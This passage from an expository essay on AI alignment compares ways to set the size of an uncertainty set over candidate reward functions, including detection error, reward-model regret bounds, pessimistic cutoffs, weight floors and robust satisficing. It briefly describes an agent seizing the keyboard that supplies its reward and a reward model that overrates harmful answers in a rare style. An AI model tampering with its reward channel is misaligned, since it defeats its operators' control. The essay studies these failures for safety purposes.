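where $L_N$ is the probability of the data under the alternative model divided by its probability under the nominal one, and the average is over data from the nominal model. An error near 0 means that the data would almost certainly expose the alternative. An error of one half means that she might as well guess.

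The decision-maker then guards against models whose detection error is at least some threshold. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) sets this threshold at 0.2, following earlier work by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) uses a threshold to choose one size for each model and so compares estimators under the same amount of doubt. Hansen and Sargent's original method instead tests the worst case for a particular decision.

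QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on asset prices, works out the case in which the alternative lowers the mean of normally distributed shocks by $w$ standard deviations:

$$e=\Phi\big(-\tfrac12 w\sqrt N\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its example uses 235 quarters of American data, in which consumption grows by about 2% a year. With a threshold of 0.2, $w$ is 0.11, which corresponds to growth of about 1.8% a year. So a cautious consumer would plan for growth being 0.2 percentage points lower than it seems, because even 59 years of data would mislead a statistician about this one time in five.

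For small changes in the weights over candidate rewards, the same formula gives a KL radius of about $2z^2/N$, where $\Phi(-z)$ equals the threshold. With $N = 80$ resolved cases, a threshold of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.018, and the agent takes A. A threshold of 0.1 gives a radius of 0.041, and the agent takes B. The agent switches from A to B when the threshold drops below about 0.13, and the theory gives no reason to choose 0.2 over 0.1.

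The method fails without resolved cases. If two rewards agree in every observed situation, $L_N$ is always 1, so the detection error is one half for every $N$. Every such reward therefore passes any threshold, even an absurd reward such as one for coins in all levels except the next. Anderson and colleagues designed the method for models that a statistician could tell apart with enough data, although the investors they study discount the future too heavily for waiting to be worthwhile. Waiting would not help to tell splintered rewards apart unless the agent meets situations in which they disagree.

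### Low error and high regret

A little data about the situations that matter may not help an agent much. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others, examines when a reward model with low average error on its training data leads to a policy with low regret. Fluri summarizes the paper in a LessWrong post. Regret is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, so it runs from 0 to 1.

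A bad policy can have high learned reward if the situations and actions it leads to are rare in the data. Suppose a chatbot could write harmful answers in an odd style, such as with an emoji in place of every space, and one training example in a thousand is in that style. A reward model that overrates those examples by the full range of the reward, and is right about everything else, has an average error of only 0.1% of that range. The best policy under this reward model may give harmful answers in that style every time. Held-out examples from the same source would not reveal the problem, because the odd style is just as rare among them.

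A small enough error does ensure low regret if the data give every combination of situation and action some probability. Fluri and colleagues prove that regret stays below $L$ if the average error, as a share of the reward's range, is less than

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of policy values}}{\text{range of rewards}}\cdot L\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $D(s,a)$ is the share of the training data with situation $s$ and action $a$. This limit cannot be improved by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$. Discounted policy values vary by at most the range of rewards divided by $1-\gamma$, so the limit is never more than $L\min D/\sqrt2$. With a million combinations, the rarest has a probability of at most one in a million, and keeping regret below 10% would require an average error of less than 0.00000007.

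Choosing the training data more carefully may not help either. Suppose the tolerated average error is 1% and there are 100 bad policies, no two of which ever take the same action in the same situation. Their shares of the training data add up to at most 100%, so at least one policy gets 1% or less. A reward model can overrate that policy without exceeding the tolerated error. The paper proves a similar result for language models trained with a penalty for moving away from the initial model, if the initial model rarely gives the bad responses.

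These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model is compatible with the data, not that training would find it, and the post acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case. But an agent choosing a reward set faces a similar problem. If it guards against every reward within a small average error of its estimate, the set may include rewards that differ completely from the estimate in a rare situation. To exclude those rewards, the agent needs a reason other than the data.

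### Cutting off the least probable candidates

The agent's prior can supply such a reason. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent with a prior over *world-models*, each of which predicts both observations and rewards. The agent updates the models' probabilities, then keeps models in order from the most probable down until their total probability exceeds a cutoff $\beta$. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value over these models.

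One of Cohen and Hutter's examples involves two models of where reward comes from. In the first, reward is whatever number someone enters at a keyboard, and in the second, it is how satisfied the operators are. Both fit the past equally well if the operators have always entered numbers that matched their satisfaction. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that has kept both models would value seizing the keyboard at no more than its value under the second model, so it would probably leave the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter offer this as an informal argument and say that reassuring arguments of this kind need more rigor.

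Their main safety theorem turns the unchanged odds into protection. Take any event $E$ that has never happened, and a model that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. If this second model starts with $c$ times the probability of the true model, it keeps exactly that ratio until $E$ happens. A high enough cutoff therefore keeps it in the set, and it makes causing $E$ worth nothing. If the true model has prior probability $w$, the agent avoids ever causing $E$ for the first time with probability at least

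$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

The theorem requires the agent's class of models to include the second model. The agent can also hand a decision to a *mentor*, such as a human, whose actions the guarantee does not cover. It does this when no policy has a positive worst-case value, and sometimes when the mentor seems likely to do much better. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. So a large set need not lead to permanent inaction if the agent has a mentor to ask.

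$\beta$ is hard to choose. Suppose $w$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.001. For 95% protection, $1-\beta$ can be at most $0.05\times0.001\times0.01$, so the cutoff has to be at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act first would raise $w$, the probability of the true model. If $w$ rose almost to 1, a cutoff of 0.99995 would be enough. But more mentoring could not raise $c$, which depends only on the prior. The designers would have to know how improbable their prior makes a catastrophe that, by assumption, they may not be able to describe.

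In the running example, raising the cutoff has the same effect as raising the coverage level of a list. The choice jumps from A to C and is never B.

The result also depends on how finely the agent divides its candidates. Suppose it replaces $R_1$ with twelve nearly identical rewards and $R_2$ with six, each with a weight of 0.05. $R_3$, with its weight of 0.1, is now the most probable candidate, so every cutoff keeps it and the agent always does nothing, even though its beliefs have hardly changed. Merging candidates that rank the policies in the same order and by similar margins would avoid this.

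### A floor under each weight

Stuart Armstrong has considered the opposite approach, in which a candidate's probability never falls below a fixed minimum. He intended this for judging how bad it would be if an AI acted on the wrong values, not for choosing its actions. But an agent could also use the minimum to choose actions, so that it never completely ignores a candidate.

Unlike the cutoff, a floor can make B the best policy. If the floor is 0.2, the weight on $R_3$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and B has the highest expected value. With three candidates the floor cannot exceed one third, where all the weights are equal and B is still the best policy.

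For candidates that no data can separate, a floor is a lower limit on the prior. This may be useful if a candidate has a tiny weight only because nobody has thought about it. However, the limit isn't based on evidence, and it prevents the agent from fully using any evidence that arrives later. Suppose the agent learns that $R_3$ is never right. With $R_1$ and $R_2$ weighted two to one, A is worth 9.33 on average and B 6.67. An agent with a floor of 0.2 keeps choosing B and loses an average of 2.67 each time, so its total loss grows for as long as it acts.

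A floor also gives more total weight to a reward that is listed in many variants. Twenty variants of $R_3$ with a floor of 1% each have a combined weight of at least 20%, enough to change the choice from A to B even if nobody believes in any of them. And no positive floor is possible for infinitely many candidates, because the weights would add up to more than 1. The agent would first need a short list, which again requires a preference for simple or natural rewards.

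### Fixing a target instead of a size

In *robust satisficing*, the decision-maker sets a target, a result that would be good enough, instead of choosing a size directly. She then looks for the decision that best meets the target when the nominal distribution is wrong. In a simple version, she picks the decision that meets the target over the largest set.

In the running example, let $q$ be the weight on $R_3$, and keep $R_1$ and $R_2$ in their two-to-one ratio. The policies are then worth

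$$V_A=9.33-19.33\,q,\qquad V_B=6.67-4.67\,q,\qquad V_C=3.$$

The table shows the largest $q$ at which each policy still meets a target. Bold marks the policy that tolerates the most.

| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 79% | **100%** |
| 4 | 28% | **57%** | never meets it |
| 6 | **17%** | 14% | never meets it |

The agent takes B for targets between 3 and about 5.8, and A for higher targets up to 9.33, which no policy can exceed. If the target is 3 or less, the agent does nothing, because doing nothing always meets the target. The choice of target therefore matters as much as the choice of radius did, but it may be easier to make, because an overseer who has no idea how probable $R_3$ is may still know what result she needs.

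Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, use a different version, which lets the result fall below the target but limits how fast it falls. For a target $\tau$ and nominal distribution $\hat P$, it finds the decision $x$ with the smallest $k$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_P[u(x,Z)]\ge\tau-k\,\Delta(P,\hat P)\qquad\text{for every distribution }P,$$

where $\Delta$ is a distance such as the Wasserstein distance. The number $k$ is the decision's *fragility*. As *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) puts it for its own version, fragility is zero if the decision always meets the target and infinite if it misses the target even when the forecast is right.

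The two versions can disagree. Suppose the nominal weight on $R_3$ is 10%, and the distance is the change in that weight. With a target of 6, A's fragility is 17.8 and B's is 4.4, so the version that minimizes fragility picks B. The other version picks A, which meets the target over a slightly wider range. B seems the better choice here, because if $R_3$ turns out to be certain, A misses the target by 16 points and B misses it by 4.

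The guarantee does not require knowing how wrong $\hat P$ is, because the permitted shortfall grows with the actual error. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) argues that when the uncertain quantity is unbounded, there may be no decision that satisfies the condition for any finite $k$, and even when there is one, the guarantee can be too restrictive to be useful. For rewards, whether a finite $k$ exists depends on the ground distance. A STARC metric, for example, puts $R_3$ and $100R_3$ at distance zero, so A's fragility could be infinite.

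In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a philosophical objection to robust satisficing as a rule for long-term policy. They discuss a version that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research organization, for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, and ask whether the rule seems sensible only because people tacitly assign them anyway. The same worry applies to the table. B meets a target of 4 as long as the weight on $R_3$ is at most 57%, while A meets it only up to 28%, but this favors B only if a weight between 28% and 57% is a serious possibility. If $R_3$ could not plausibly have a weight above 15%, both policies would meet the target and A would be worth more.

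Long, Sim and Zhou report better results on new data in numerical studies of portfolios and of distributing inventory across a network. The decision-makers in these studies had a sample from which to build $\hat P$, so the studies do not show how well the method works when the center of the set is a guess.

### Working from the break-even weights

Under all of these rules, the agent still has to make a judgement about $R_3$, but it can make that judgement much easier by first finding out how precise it has to be. With $R_1$ and $R_2$ still in a two-to-one ratio, A is best while the weight on $R_3$ is below 18%, B is best from 18% to 79%, and C is best above that. The agent can find these *break-even weights*, 18% and 79%, without any data about which candidate is right.

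The two-to-one ratio came from the resolved cases, but the break-even weights hardly depend on it. Whatever the ratio, the first weight is between 14% and 20% and the second is between 75% and 80%.

The agent does not need a single weight for $R_3$ either. Suppose an overseer can say only that its weight is no more than some upper limit. A and B both do worse as that weight rises, so their worst cases are at the limit:

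| Upper limit on $R_3$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **7.4** | 6.2 | 3 |
| 25% | 4.5 | **5.5** | 3 |
| 50% | −0.3 | **4.3** | 3 |
| 90% | −8.1 | 2.5 | **3** |

An overseer who hesitates between 25% and 50% doesn't need to decide, because the agent takes B in either case. If she hesitates between 10% and 25%, her choice can change the agent's action, but a mistake loses little when the true weight is close to the break-even weight. The loss is larger when the true weight is farther away. Taking A instead of B loses 1 point if the true weight is 25% and 4.7 points if it is 50%.

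The overseer still has to use judgement to set the limit. She might consider how natural each reward is as an interpretation of the training, or what the designers were trying to achieve. Her limit has no coverage guarantee, but the agent can identify exactly which decision depends on it, which it cannot do for a radius of 0.037 or a cutoff of 0.95.

The same calculation shows when to ask for more information. If the agent could learn whether $R_3$ is right before acting, it would take C if so and A otherwise, for an expected value of $9.33-6.33\,q$. At a weight of 10%, this is 1.3 more than it can get without asking. The gain is largest at the break-even weight of 18%, where A and B have equal expected value. It reaches 2.4 there and falls to 1.4 at 79%. If asking would reduce expected value by less than this gain, the agent should ask before trying to refine the set.

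### The steps in order

1. List the candidate rewards that fit the training data and make sense as readings of it. Merge those that rank the available policies alike and by similar margins.
2. Give all the candidates a common reference point, such as the value of doing nothing, and decide how much a loss under one counts against a gain under another.
3. Work out the value of every policy under every candidate.
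4. Find the weights at which the best policy changes. If several candidates count against the same policy, vary their weights together as well as separately.
5. Look for resolved cases in which these candidates disagreed. If there are enough, and the new situation resembles them, choose the size from the data, for example by conformal calibration.
6. If there are not, ask the overseer which candidate is right, as long as the answer is worth more than it costs.
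7. If she cannot say, ask her for an upper limit on the weight of each candidate that could change the choice. Take the policy with the best worst case within those limits.
8. Add one more plausible candidate and repeat the calculation.

The last step is to test whether the set is too small. An agent that lists only $R_1$ and $R_2$ takes A. If it adds $R_3$ with an upper limit of 25%, it switches to B, so the shorter list left out a reward that affects the choice. The new candidate has to be plausible, because someone can invent a reward that punishes almost any policy, and if such rewards counted, every set would be too small.

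A set is probably too large if it rejects every policy except inaction. In the running example, inaction is the right choice only if $R_3$ has a weight above 79%. If nobody would defend such a weight, the agent is guarding against a case too unlikely to justify doing nothing. This sign is not conclusive, because sometimes every available action is too dangerous.
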